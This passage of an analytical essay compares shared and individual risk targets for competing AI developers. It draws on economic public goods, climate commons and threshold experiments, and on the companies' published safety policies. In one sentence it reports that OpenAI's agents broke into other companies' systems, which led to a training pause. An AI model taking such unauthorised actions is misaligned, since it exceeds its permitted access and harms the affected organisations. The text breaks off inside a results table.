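# Shared and individual targets for coordination among competing AI developers

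## What does it mean for competing AI developers to share a target?

A few frontier developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, compete to build the most capable general AI models. Each has published a safety policy that sets limits for its own models. An alternative would be a single limit on all the developers together.

AI developers share a target when they all promise to keep their combined risk below one level, so that they succeed or fail together. With individual targets, each developer promises to keep the risk from its own models below a certain level, and succeeds or fails separately. Researchers have compared the two arrangements mostly in laboratory games about climate and common resources. Little of the direct evidence comes from AI, so any lesson for AI companies is an extrapolation from other settings.

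*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes how an individual target works. A company estimates the risk of something it plans to do. If the estimate is above the threshold, it adds safety measures and estimates again, and it goes ahead only once the figure is low enough. The procedure doesn't require it to consider the risks from other companies. Suppose five developers each hold the yearly chance of a catastrophe from their own models at 1 per cent. If the five risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 per cent, even though every developer has met its target. A sixth developer with the same level of risk brings it to about 5.9 per cent. A shared limit of 1 per cent on the combined risk would rule this out, but it would leave open which company has to cut its risk, and by how much.

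Real risks do not combine so neatly. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that two models with slightly different abilities could do more harm in combination than either could alone, and that small increases in risk that each company finds acceptable can add up over time. But once a capable model with weak safeguards is available, a second one like it may add little risk. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used this argument to justify clauses that let them relax their own safeguards in such a case. The combined risk therefore can't be calculated from the developers' separate figures alone, and a shared target would need its own method of measurement.

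Anthropic now describes its own problem in these terms. Its earlier policies committed it to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level regardless of what its rivals did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues instead that for society "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole", and separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

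Some proposals would set the same individual target for every company. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common minimum standard and a shared procedure for measuring whether each company meets it. This would make the companies' promises comparable, but the target would not be shared, because each company would still pass or fail by its own result.

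### Why groups underpay for things they want

The standard example of the underlying problem is a commons dilemma, in which each party gains by taking more from a shared resource but all lose if everyone does. Herders who share an open pasture all do best if nobody overgrazes it, yet each does best in the short run by keeping as large a herd as possible. *Preschoolers are sensitive to free riding in a public goods game* traces this example to the ecologist Garrett Hardin and also describes a case in which the resource doesn't run out. German households owe a fee for public television, but those that don't pay can still watch.

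Television of this sort is a public good, a benefit that everyone enjoys whether or not they helped pay for it. Enjoying such a benefit while leaving its cost to others is free riding. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, draw the line between the two cases by asking whether one party's use leaves less for the rest. Ocean fish stocks fall on one side of it and a low risk of world war on the other. They think AI safety may belong with the low risk of war, and that markets may supply too little of it, because a company pays for its own safety measures while the benefits go to everyone. (A cap on combined risk would bring back something of the pasture, since each developer's risk would use up room that the others wanted.)

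Experimenters study this with the public goods game. Each of N players receives an endowment e, and player i puts some amount c<sub>i</sub> of it into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally, so that every player gets back m units for each unit in it, whoever put it there:

$$\pi_i = e - c_i + m\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j, \qquad \frac{1}{N} < m < 1$$

The dilemma arises because m is between 1/N and 1. A player who gives one unit gets back m, which is less than one, but the group as a whole gets back N × m, which is more than one. With four players and m = 0.4, a player who gives one unit gets back 0.4 and so loses 0.6. The group gets back 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, so its total payoff rises by 0.6.

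*Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* reports an experiment with exactly these numbers. The players were 182 young men at a German university, in groups of four, each with 20 units. If all four give everything, each ends with 32 units. If one gives nothing while the other three give everything, the free rider ends with 44 and the others with 24. If nobody gives, all stay at 20. A unit was worth about five euro cents, so each player had only about one euro at stake, and results of this kind may not apply to companies that spend billions.

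If eight players share the pot and the experimenter still multiplies it by 1.6, m falls to 0.2 and the giver's net cost rises to 0.8, although the group gains as much per unit as before. If m is instead above 1 for some player, because she captures an unusually large part of the benefit, she will give regardless of what the others do. Blomquist and colleagues, following the economist Mancur Olson, call parties in this position a "privileged group" and suggest that states might sometimes be one where AI safety is concerned.

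### An instruction, a payment rule or a commitment

People use "shared target" to mean three different things, and the four-player game shows how much they differ. In this example, the shared target is 40 units in the pot, and the individual target is 10 units from each player.

A shared target may be only an instruction, where the experimenter asks the group to reach 40 and changes nothing else. Each unit still costs its giver 0.6, so a player who cares only about money still gives nothing. Any effect of the instruction must come from what players think is right or what they expect of one another.

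A shared target can also be a payment rule. Suppose each player earns a bonus of 8 units if the pot reaches 40. A player who expects 30 from the other three can give 10 at a net cost of 6, collect the bonus and come out 2 ahead. If she expects only 20 from them, she would have to give all 20 of her units at a net cost of 12, which is more than the bonus is worth. If she expects 40 from them, she can free ride and still collect the bonus. If the same bonus instead goes to each player who gives 10, she gains 2 by giving 10 whatever the others do. The individual rule is more reliable in this toy case, but whoever runs it has to observe each player's contribution, while the shared rule requires only the total.

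A shared target can also be a commitment that binds the players. Suppose the four sign a contract under which each gives 10, and the contract takes effect only if all four sign. Each then ends with 20 − 10 + 16 = 26. If one player refuses to sign, the others are released too, and if nobody then gives, she ends with 20. She is therefore better off signing, whereas a separate pledge to give 10 would leave her 6 units worse off whatever the others do. A promise like this contract, in which each party's duty depends on the others accepting it, is a common commitment. After signing, each player could still gain 6 units by breaking the contract, so something has to hold them to it.

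Among AI developers, a joint statement of aims would be an instruction, an insurance rebate that depended on the whole industry's safety record would be a payment rule, and an agreement that lapsed if any major company stayed out would be a commitment. Instructions could do little even if binding commitments work well, so evidence about one does not show how well the other works.

### People who give if others give

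Each player would make the most money by keeping everything. But some people, called conditional cooperators, cooperate if they expect the others to.

*The determinants of trust* measures the trait in groups of four, using samples from six OECD countries. Each participant states how much of 10 units she would contribute if the other three contributed an average of 0, of 1, and so on up to 10. The researchers then fit a line through her answers and take its slope. A slope of 1 means that she contributes one more unit for each unit increase in the others' average, and a slope of 0 means that she does not respond to their contributions. *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* uses similar tables to sort people into three types. To encourage honest answers, the experimenters use the table to set the actual contribution of one randomly chosen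 member of the group.

Conditional cooperation can sustain a group's contributions or let them decline. If every member starts by giving 10 units and then gives 80 per cent of the others' average contribution in the previous round, each member's contribution falls to 3.3 units after five more rounds, even though no one set out to free ride.

Companies have also made conditional commitments. Anthropic's policy commits it to follow its industry-wide recommendations in cases where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six developers referred, explicitly or by implication, to risk relative to their competitors' models, which in practice could mean lowering safeguards when a rival's are weaker. Unlike players in laboratory experiments, who can respond to an exact figure for what the others gave, a company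 has to guess at a rival's safeguards from partial information. Williams and colleagues worry that it will guess too low and relax its own safeguards unnecessarily.

### Why developers say they cannot act alone

Anthropic writes that it cannot commit unilaterally to its own recommendations for the industry, because if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. As Anterola and colleagues note, Google DeepMind expects its framework to protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations offer similar protection, and OpenAI makes its risk assessment depend partly on what others do. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies took the same view in a July 2026 statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likened the situation to the prisoner's dilemma,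 a game in which each player does better by defecting although both would do better if neither did. These are the companies' and their employees' own accounts, and it is convenient for a company to believe that it cannot slow down alone. Companies can delay briefly on their own. OpenAI paused some training after its agents broke into other companies' systems that July, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. But the companies doubt that one of them could slow down for long, or by much, without falling behind. Theorists model this as a race game, in which players choose between safe, slow progress and unsafe, fast progress towards a prize.

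### Five conditions for cooperation

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, asked what would make competing AI companies more likely to cooperate. They use "cooperate" to mean maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, so companies can cooperate and still compete on everything else. They call this a collective action problem because all the companies would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes defecting is in its own interest, given what it expects the others to do.

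They reduce the problem to two companies. Let a be a company's payoff if both cooperate, b if it cooperates and the other defects, c if it defects while the other cooperates, and d if both defect. If p is the probability it assigns to the other's cooperation, cooperating is rational when

$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b \;>\; p\,c + (1-p)\,d$$

Each of the five conditions changes one term of this inequality. The examples come from OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), which summarizes the paper for general readers.

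| Condition | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | raises p | Companies disclose what they invest in safety |
| Shared upside | raises a | Fraud and risk specialists from different firms compare methods at joint events |
| Low exposure | raises b | The EU market requires lead-free solder, so a firm that complies loses little to one that does not |
| Low advantage | lowers c | A USB connector that departs from the standard fits few devices |
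| Shared downside | lowers d | After the Three Mile Island accident, the US nuclear industry set up its own safety inspectorate |

When defecting is the better choice whatever others do, trust can't make cooperation rational until the payoffs change. In the public goods game, if the other three players either all give everything or all give nothing, then a = 32, b = 8, c = 44 and d = 20. The left side of the inequality is 12 units below the right for every value of p, so even a player who is certain the others will give does better by keeping her money. A fine on anyone who keeps her money while the others give lowers c from 44 to 28, which makes giving rational once p exceeds 0.75. With the fine in place, raising a or b by 8 units, or lowering c or d by 8, reduces that threshold to 0.5.

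Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out that cooperation comes in degrees, that a company may neglect safety without ever deciding to, and that rivals may be unable to tell whether it is keeping an agreement. They also assume at least a moderate advantage to moving first, without which companies have less reason to cut corners. But they think a one-off game makes matters look worse than they are, since companies that meet repeatedly can reward and punish each other.

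The three senses of a shared target affect different terms of the inequality. An instruction does not change the material payoffs, so it can work only by changing p or how much a player cares about the others. A bonus for a joint result raises a, but it also raises c if the others can reach the target without the player. A common commitment addresses b, because a party whose duty lapses when the others refuse does not end up fulfilling it alone.

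## Does a common goal make people take less from a shared resource?

Much of the interest in common goals goes back to the social psychologist Muzafer Sherif. In 1954 he and his colleagues divided boys at a summer camp in Oklahoma into two groups and had them compete in a tournament. The groups became openly hostile. Relations improved once the boys faced problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a breakdown in the camp's water supply. Sherif used the term "superordinate goal" for a goal that both sides want and neither can reach without the other.

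In two 2021 experiments on commons dilemmas, players with a shared goal took less from the common resource than players with individual goals. One experiment was about the climate and the other about a renewable resource such as a fishery; neither involved AI. The shared goal was mainly an instruction in the climate experiment but a payment rule in the resource experiment, so the two findings support each other less than they seem to.

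### One growth target or four

Li, Sewell and colleagues (2021), in *The climate commons dilemma*, recruited 600 US residents through the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk to play the Climate Commons Game in 150 groups of four. Each player runs one economy for 70 rounds, which represent years. In each round, the player moves a slider between −1 and +1 to slow the economy's growth or speed it up. Growing fast benefits the player immediately, but growth produces emissions. Emissions from all four economies build up in a shared atmosphere and gradually raise the temperature, which makes further growth harder for everyone many rounds later.

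Every economy started with an index of 25, which made the global index 100, and the world started 0.6°C warmer than before industrialisation. After each round, the players saw their own index, the global index, the carbon dioxide concentration and the temperature. They did not see one another's indices, so a player could tell that the others together were growing fast, but not which ones.

A player in this game cooperates by taking less from the shared resource, rather than by giving up something she already has, as in a public goods game. Li and colleagues think taking less is closer to real climate policy, where a country forgoes growth, and they point out that people often choose differently in the two kinds of game.

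Groups with the shared goal had to double the global index to 200 and keep it there. In groups with individual goals, each player had to double her own index to 50 and keep it there. If all four players did so, the global index would also reach 200. Half of the groups also had a climate goal, which was to keep warming within 2°C of the pre-industrial average. Every player earned a flat $3 whatever happened, so the shared goal carried no financial incentive.

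The economy, carbon dioxide and temperature all climbed more slowly from round to round under the shared growth goal than under individual goals. They also climbed more slowly in groups with the 2°C goal, and the two effects were additive. Players with individual goals pushed growth harder at the start and then cut it back more sharply. By round 70 the economies were at a similar level in all conditions, but the climate was warmer in the groups with individual goals.

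The game was hard under both instructions. In almost all conditions, the average global index peaked around round 30 and then fell as warming took hold, so the typical group did not keep its earlier gains.

### Why a change of wording might matter

Li and colleagues explain the result in Sherif's terms: people who adopt a goal that requires cooperation also adopt cooperation as a goal. This may be right, but simple arithmetic could produce some of the same effect. Suppose one of the four players lets her economy grow to 80. Under individual goals, the other three still aim for 50 each, which would bring the total to 230. Under the shared goal, they can stop at 40 each and keep the total at 200, though the four economies end up further apart. Players who merely followed their instructions, without considering one another, would then emit less under the shared goal. But if one player falls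 short of 50, the shared goal gives the others a reason to grow more. The arithmetic therefore helps explain the result only if players overshot more often than they fell short.

Overshooting isn't necessarily selfish either. *Causal knowledge promotes behavioral self-regulation* (Sewell, Rayner and colleagues, 2017) used an earlier version of the task, in which people tried to at least double an economy and had no environmental target. As Li and colleagues summarise it, people managed their economies sustainably only with both an accurate picture of the climate system and a chance to learn how warming would hurt growth. Some players with individual goals may have damaged the climate because they misjudged the delay, which would fit their fast start and sharp cutback. High emissions in this game therefore can't be taken as a pure measure of unwillingness to cooperate.

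A more important limitation is that the target the players shared was for growth. When the experimenters stated a temperature limit, it applied to the whole group, and no player ever had her own emissions limit. The experiment therefore does not compare one shared limit on harm with a separate limit for each party, which is the choice frontier developers would face over risk. It is closer to replacing each company's own target for progress with a joint target for the industry. The 2°C goal is more like a cap on combined risk, but the experimenters compared it only with having no stated climate goal.

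### When players earn money by growing

Experiment 2 added a financial reason to grow. Li and colleagues recruited 741 people, again through Mechanical Turk, for 83 groups meant to have ten members each. Each economy started at 10, and the slider ran from −0.5 to +0.5. After a five-minute wait, a session could begin with as few as seven people, and the software filled the empty seats by copying the average choice of the group's real members. If every group had ten seats, the software filled 89 of the 830, or about 11 per cent.

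Every group now had a 2°C limit, which was easier to meet than before because the experimenters counted warming from the start of the game. Each player received $3.50 for taking part and 10 cents for every point by which her own economy grew. She also received a $1 bonus if the climate goal and the economic goal were both met. A player who doubled her economy from 10 to 20 thus earned $1 from growth, as much as the bonus.

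The effect was in the same direction as in the smaller groups. Under the shared goal, the economy, carbon dioxide and temperature all rose more slowly. It is encouraging that the pattern held in larger groups and with money at stake, although only a few dollars.

However, the bonus meant that the two conditions no longer differed only in wording. Suppose the group stays within the temperature limit, and one player's economy stands at 11 while the other nine average 21, for a total of 200. Under the shared goal she already gets the bonus, and growing to 20 would earn her another 90 cents. Under an individual goal she gets no bonus until she reaches 20, so the same growth would earn her $1.90. The shared goal therefore reduced what she stood to gain from growing. Some of the players who held back may have been free riding on the others' growth, and in this game such free riding helps the climate.

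An AI company in the same position would share in the benefits of useful models while leaving its rivals to develop them. That would slow the company down, but companies compete for customers and investment, and they currently receive nothing like the $1 bonus for the industry's joint progress.

### What players know about one another's knowledge

Conditional cooperators need some reason to expect others to cooperate. In a climate game, this includes believing that the other players understand why growth must slow. Li and colleagues therefore varied common knowledge. The philosopher David Lewis defined a fact as common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. People do not reason through infinitely many steps, so the experiment used a weaker version, in which players have good reason to believe that the others have the same information.

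All players in Experiment 2 read an explanation of how growth leads to warming and how warming later hurts growth. Some groups were also told that everyone had received the same information, while the rest were told that other players might not have received it. The groups therefore differed only in what players could assume about what the others knew.

The effect depended on the kind of growth goal:

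| Effect of common knowledge on | With the shared growth goal | With individual growth goals |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | Faster | Little gain |
| Carbon dioxide and warming | Little extra carbon dioxide and no clear extra warming | Faster increase in both |
| Inequality | Slower increase, by a larger margin | Somewhat slower increase |

Groups with a shared goal used common knowledge to grow faster, while slightly harming the climate. Li and colleagues say in their abstract that common knowledge helped groups limit warming, but there is no sign that it made the world cooler for groups with a shared goal. They suppose that these groups could coordinate better, and that common knowledge made players with individual goals compete harder.

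It isn't obvious why being sure that rivals understand the climate system should make players compete more. A player who is sure of this may expect her rivals to grow while growth is still easy, and hurry to do the same. She can't predict them in this way if she suspects they are confused. This explanation is a guess, because the experimenters inferred the competition from emissions and didn't observe the players' reasoning.

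If the same interaction occurred among AI developers, publishing evidence of a danger to all of them could help if they had a joint goal but speed up their race if they did not. One interaction in one online game is weak evidence for this conclusion. Kashima, Li and colleagues describe the same pattern in a conference abstract, *Climate Change Mitigation as a Collective Action Problem in Complex Social-Ecological Systems*, but their team overlaps with the original one, so the abstract is not an independent replication.

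### A cooler world with wider gaps

A group can slow its growth if every member holds back a little, or if a few members hold back a lot while the rest carry on. To distinguish the two, Li and colleagues calculated the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 (all equal) towards 1 (one party has everything), for each group in Experiment 2, where all economies had started at the same size.

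Inequality generally rose during the game, and it rose faster under the shared goal. Common knowledge slowed the increase, particularly in groups with a shared goal, but those groups still ended up more unequal than groups with individual goals. The researchers suggest that common knowledge helped because players could see the global index and adjust their own growth in proportion to it. Players could not transfer money afterwards, so those who had held back could not get compensation from those who had not.

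Li and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign of self-sacrifice and altruism. Players who held back did give up money, since a player who finished five points below what she could have reached lost 50 cents. But the Gini coefficient measures only how unequal the economies were. It could be the same whether a player grew slowly out of generosity, because she hoped to collect the group bonus without growing, or because she had stopped paying attention. To tell these apart, we would want to know at least whether the slow growers were responding to the temperature.

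The researchers say that the inequality result needs replication. They also list ways the game is simpler than the world: all the economies start equal, warming hurts them equally, and no clean technology lets a player grow without emitting. The game is simpler than AI development in similar ways, since frontier developers differ in money, computing power and market position, and a company can invest in safeguards as well as slow down. Applying findings from such games to AI companies requires a further step beyond applying them to climate policy, which *How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (2026), a review of 165 sources, concludes is itself not straightforward.

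### Paying only the more productive group

Tu, D'Odorico and colleagues (2021), in *The emergence of cooperation from shared goals in the Systemic Sustainability Game*, put players in groups of 20 and gave each group a renewable resource to harvest. At each step, a player chooses between a smaller harvest that is sustainable if everyone takes it and a larger one that is not. Her income at that step is her extraction rate multiplied by the current level of the resource, so a player who takes the larger harvest always earns 57 per cent more than one who takes the smaller. She can see her own income, the level of the resource, and one neighbour's choice and income, so she can see that the larger harvest earns more.

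The resource grows back by itself, quickly at medium levels and slowly when it is nearly full or nearly gone. If R is its level as a fraction of the maximum and x is the share of players who choose the smaller harvest, then with the values used in the experiment

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = 2R\,\bigl(1 - R - [\,0.7x + 1.1(1-x)\,]\bigr)$$

The expression in square brackets is the pressure from harvesting. It is 0.7 if everyone cooperates and 1.1 if nobody does. The resource stops changing when the bracketed pressure equals 1 − R, which gives

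$$R = 1 - [\,0.7x + 1.1(1-x)\,] = 0.4x - 0.1$$

This is positive only if x is above 0.25. With 20 players, the resource eventually disappears if five cooperate and survives at a very low level if six do.

Tu and colleagues compared two pay schemes. Under individual pay, each player's reward depended on her own harvest. Under team pay, only members of the group with the larger total harvest received anything. They ran three sessions at Yunnan University in China and three at the University of California, Berkeley. The table shows the approximate shares of cooperators they reported, along with the resource levels and group harvests that follow from the equation if those shares stay constant.

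| Setting | Share cooperating (x) | Resource level in the long run | Group's harvest per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, individual pay | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| US, individual pay | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| US, team pay | 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| China, team pay | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Full cooperation, for comparison | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

In China, the change of payment rule saved the resource. In the US, cooperation was already above the threshold under individual pay, so by this equation a small stock would have survived anyway. But cooperation was close enough to the threshold that an increase of only 20 percentage points more than doubled both the resource and the harvest.

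Tu and colleagues suggest that culture may explain the difference between the countries. But they ran only three sessions at one university in each country, so the difference could as easily reflect who signed up. They also had fewer independent observations than games, because the same people played all the games in a session. Each of the six sessions had two groups of 20 seats, making 12 groups in total, whereas Li and colleagues had 150 groups in one experiment and 83 in the other.

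### What the two payment rules rewarded

The details of the rules make it hard to interpret the comparison between individual and team pay as a test of individual versus shared goals.

Under individual pay, the members of a group divided a fixed pot in proportion to their harvests. In the example that the players read, 20 people shared $200. The group would earn that amount whether it preserved the resource or destroyed it, and a player could earn more only by harvesting more than the others did. The instructions said that to get a higher reward, a participant "should obtain a higher payoff than others". They also labelled the two choices "cooperation" and "defection". So individual pay was in effect a contest within each group, and nobody had a financial reason to look after the resource.

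A fixed price for each unit harvested would have been a milder individual rule. Suppose seven of the 20 players cooperate, which keeps the resource at 0.04. Each cooperator then harvests 0.0028 per unit of time. If one of them switches to the larger harvest, the resource falls to 0.02 and her own harvest falls to 0.0022, so she loses in the long run. A purely selfish but far-sighted player would keep cooperating, and the resource would survive. Some of the difference Tu and colleagues found may therefore be due to an unusually harsh version of individual pay.

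Under team pay, the group with the larger total harvest received the pot and the other group received nothing. The winners still divided the money in proportion to their own harvests, so players were still tempted to take more than their neighbours. With 16 of 20 players cooperating, a cooperator's share of a $200 pot is about $9.00. If she alone switches to taking more, the group's total harvest falls by about 7 per cent, but her share rises to $13.75. If her group had an even chance of winning before, she still earns more on average by switching unless it cuts that chance to below about 33 per cent.

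It might do so if the rival group is closely matched, because a 7 per cent smaller harvest could then decide the contest. The competition between the groups gives a member a financial reason to cooperate with her own side. In this respect team pay is more like the tournament Sherif used to set the boys against each other than the water shortage that brought them together.

If all frontier developers joined an agreement, they would have no outside group to beat. If only some joined, they might see themselves as competing with a rival bloc. That situation would still differ from the experiment, where the two groups harvested separate resources and could not damage each other's stock. Two blocs of AI developers racing each other would impose risks on each other and on everyone else.

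The order of play is a further problem, because every group played ten games under individual pay and then ten under team pay. By the time they switched, players had seen what overharvesting did to the resource, which may have led some to cooperate more. Others may have cooperated less because they had lost faith in their group. The design can't separate these effects from the effect of the payment rule, as it could have if half of the groups had started with team pay.

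Tu and colleagues also fit a mathematical model to the results. In the model, players choose how strongly to follow the more profitable strategy so as to maximise their accumulated income. They destroy the resource if they plan only one step ahead, but cooperate until just before the end if they plan over a long enough game. The researchers used the short-sighted version for individual pay and the far-sighted version for team pay, and the model fits the data well. This shows that behaviour in the two conditions resembled short and long planning, but not that the shared goal lengthened the players' horizons, because the researchers built that difference into the model.

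The paper claims to "prove that common goals favor cooperation", but the experiment supports only the narrower claim that cooperation rose when players who had been competing against members of their own group began competing alongside them.

### How a divided reward weakens effort

Neither experiment tested the simplest kind of joint reward, in which a group earns a sum of money and divides it equally. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this case in "Moral Hazard in Teams" (1982). As in the public goods game, each member bears the full cost of her contribution but gets back only a fraction of the income it adds, 1/N in a team of N. In a team of ten, a member whose extra work costs her $30 and raises the team's income by $100 gets back $10.

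Changing the shares doesn't solve the problem, because giving one member more of each extra dollar leaves less for the others. Holmström showed that if a team always divides exactly what it earns among its members, no way of dividing it can make the best level of effort an equilibrium, where nobody gains by doing less. An outsider can help by withholding all the money unless the team's output reaches the best level, because any member who slacks off could then lose her whole share. Tu and colleagues acted as such an outsider when they kept the losing group's pot. Experimenters create a similar all-or-nothing reward in threshold games, where contributions pay off only if their total reaches a set level by a deadline.

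Equal division discourages people from working for the group, as Holmström argues, but it also removes their reason to overharvest. In the resource game, holding back takes no work, and a player gives up only the extra harvest. If the group pooled its harvest and divided it equally, a player who overharvested would get only one twentieth of what she took. With 16 of 20 players cooperating, an equal share would be 0.0172 per unit of time. If one of the cooperators switched to the larger harvest, everyone's share, including hers, would fall to 0.0160.

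In AI safety, delaying a dangerous model mostly requires restraint, while testing it and building safeguards mostly requires costly effort. Sharing profits across the industry could make companies more willing to delay but less willing to pay for the testing and safeguards that would make the delay useful. Each company's safety work would therefore need separate funding or a separate requirement.

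Equal division weakens effort most in large groups, which could try to reduce this effect by splitting into subgroups. *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* reports a climate game, also with a threshold, in which giving subgroups their own targets and rewards worked better than relying on a global target alone.

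## When do groups reach a common target, and when do they fall short?

In a threshold game, a group gets no credit for coming close to its target. Since 2008, researchers have used these games to study climate agreements. Some groups reach their targets almost every time and others almost never, depending on what the players stand to lose and what they know. The players were mostly students, and none represented AI companies.

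### Six players and €120

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the version of the collective-risk game that many later experimenters have copied. *Combating climate change* (Cloos and Greiff, 2021) summarises its rules and results. Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common account without knowing what the others are choosing that round. The target is €120 by the end of the tenth round, which is the total if everyone gives €2 each time.

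If the group reaches the target, each player keeps the money she has not contributed. If it falls short, the players lose all their remaining money with a probability they know from the start. Players don't get their contributions back in either case. The experimenters set the probability of loss at 90, 50 or 10 per cent, with ten groups at each level.

| Chance of losing everything after a failure | Groups that reached €120 | Average total given | Each player's payoff if all give €2 a round | Each player's expected payoff if nobody gives |
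|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €118.20 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €92.20 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €73.00 | €20 | €36 |

The success rates should be read alongside the last two columns. When the chance of loss is 10 per cent, players do better on average by ignoring the target, so missing it doesn't mean they failed to cooperate. If they made a mistake, it was giving €73 towards a target they then missed. At 50 per cent, reaching the target and ignoring it pay the same on average, although a cautious player would prefer a certain €20 to an even chance of €40 or nothing. The target was clearly worth reaching only at 90 per cent, where half of the groups reached it.

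Almost everyone gave €2 in the first round, whatever the chance of loss. Contributions then declined, especially in the groups with a lower chance of loss. A shared target for AI risk could run into the same difficulty if developers disagree about the danger. If one company thinks a catastrophe is 90 per cent likely without joint action and another thinks it is 10 per cent likely, the first has a reason to contribute that the second lacks, even if both sign the same statement.

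### Why a selfish player might pay

A threshold gives a selfish player a reason to pay if her contribution decides the outcome, as the bonus for a joint result did in the four-player public goods game. In the 2008 game, let g be the gap between the target and what the other five players give in total, and let p be the chance of losing everything after a failure. If she closes the gap, she keeps 40 − g for certain. If she gives nothing, she keeps all €40 with probability 1 − p. Closing the gap is better on average when

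$$40 - g > 40(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad g < 40p$$

When p is 90 per cent, she gains by closing any gap smaller than €36. If the others give €100, she does better to give €20 and keep €20, because keeping all €40 would leave her with only €4 on average.

Her best choice therefore depends on what she expects the others to give, which makes this largely a coordination problem. Everyone giving €20 is a stable outcome, because a player who gives less makes the group fail and ends up worse off. Everyone giving nothing is also stable, because no player can raise €120 alone. There are also many unequal ways to reach exactly €120, so players may hold back, hoping somebody else will pay more. They can't hold back for long, because six players can add at most €24 in a round. A group with less than €96 before the last round has already failed.

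*Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* applies this reasoning to states. A large emitter such as China or the United States would have a selfish reason to cut its emissions if it were confident that enough others would cut theirs, and if its own cuts would then avert a catastrophe. A small country could rarely be in that position. There are few enough frontier developers that a single company's conduct might decide the outcome, but the company would also have to know that its conduct was decisive.

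### When nobody knows where the threshold is

The players in the 2008 game knew that €120 was enough. Climate negotiators have no such figure, because scientists can't say exactly how much warming would cause a disaster such as the collapse of an ice sheet. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how much this uncertainty matters. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and put them in 40 groups of ten, without telling them that the game was about climate.

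Players contributed by buying poker chips, up to ten at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Each player had €11 to spend on chips and another €20 that could be lost but not spent. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged to buy a certain number of chips, but neither was binding.

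If everyone buys 15 chips, each pays €6 and ends with €32.50. If one player instead buys none, she saves €6, but the group has only 135 chips, so she loses €15, plus the €0.75 she would have received from the missing chips. It is therefore in her interest to keep her pledge as long as she expects the others to keep theirs.

In some groups, the players knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely. A spinning wheel set the threshold after they had bought their chips. Each chip within this range lowers the chance of loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player, and the ordinary payment of €0.05 brings each player's gain to €0.20. The uncertainty therefore turns the coordination problem back into one of free riding, because a player who buys an expensive chip for €1 loses money on it, although the ten players together gain €2.

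The table gives the average result for each set of ten groups. The pledges are the sum for all ten players.

| What the players knew | Chips proposed for the group | Chips pledged | Chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 150, loss €15 | 151.9 | 147 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 149.1 | 144 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss €15 | 166.3 | 158 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
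| Both uncertain | 167.0 | 155 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm coordination. Uncertainty about the threshold led players to propose higher joint targets and pledge more, but they bought about half as many chips as players who knew the threshold. Of the players who knew it, 98 per cent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, while about four in five of those who did not bought fewer. Some players later said they had chosen their proposals to motivate the others. An ambitious joint target may therefore be a poor guide to what its signatories will do.

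Even when everyone knew the threshold, one unreliable member could make the group fall short. In both failures in the first row, a single player bought far fewer chips than she had pledged.

The arithmetic also suggests how precisely players need to know the threshold. If it lies somewhere in a range of W chips, each chip in that range is worth

$$\frac{15}{W} + 0.05$$

euros to its buyer. This is more than the price of €1 only if W is below about 16. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg tested the prediction that collective action should succeed on one side of such a dividing line and fail on the other. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, report the results. Of the groups that knew the threshold was 150, 80 per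 cent avoided the loss. None did when the range was 100 to 200, 135 to 165 or even 140 to 160. When it was 145 to 155, 40 per cent did.

Narrowing the range of uncertainty from 100 chips to 20 saved no group. If the same held for AI, research on where the danger lies could make good progress for years without making developers more willing to act together.

### A warning halfway through

Scientists may learn more about a threshold as they approach it. Hurlstone and colleagues built this into a game for 240 people at the University of Western Australia. The rules resembled those of the 2008 game, with six players, $40 each and ten rounds, but players in groups that fell short of the threshold were certain to lose 90 per cent of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some of these groups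 unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

Since the threshold averaged $120 in every condition, the researchers compared how many groups gave at least that much:

| What the players knew | Average total given | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119.00 | 90% |
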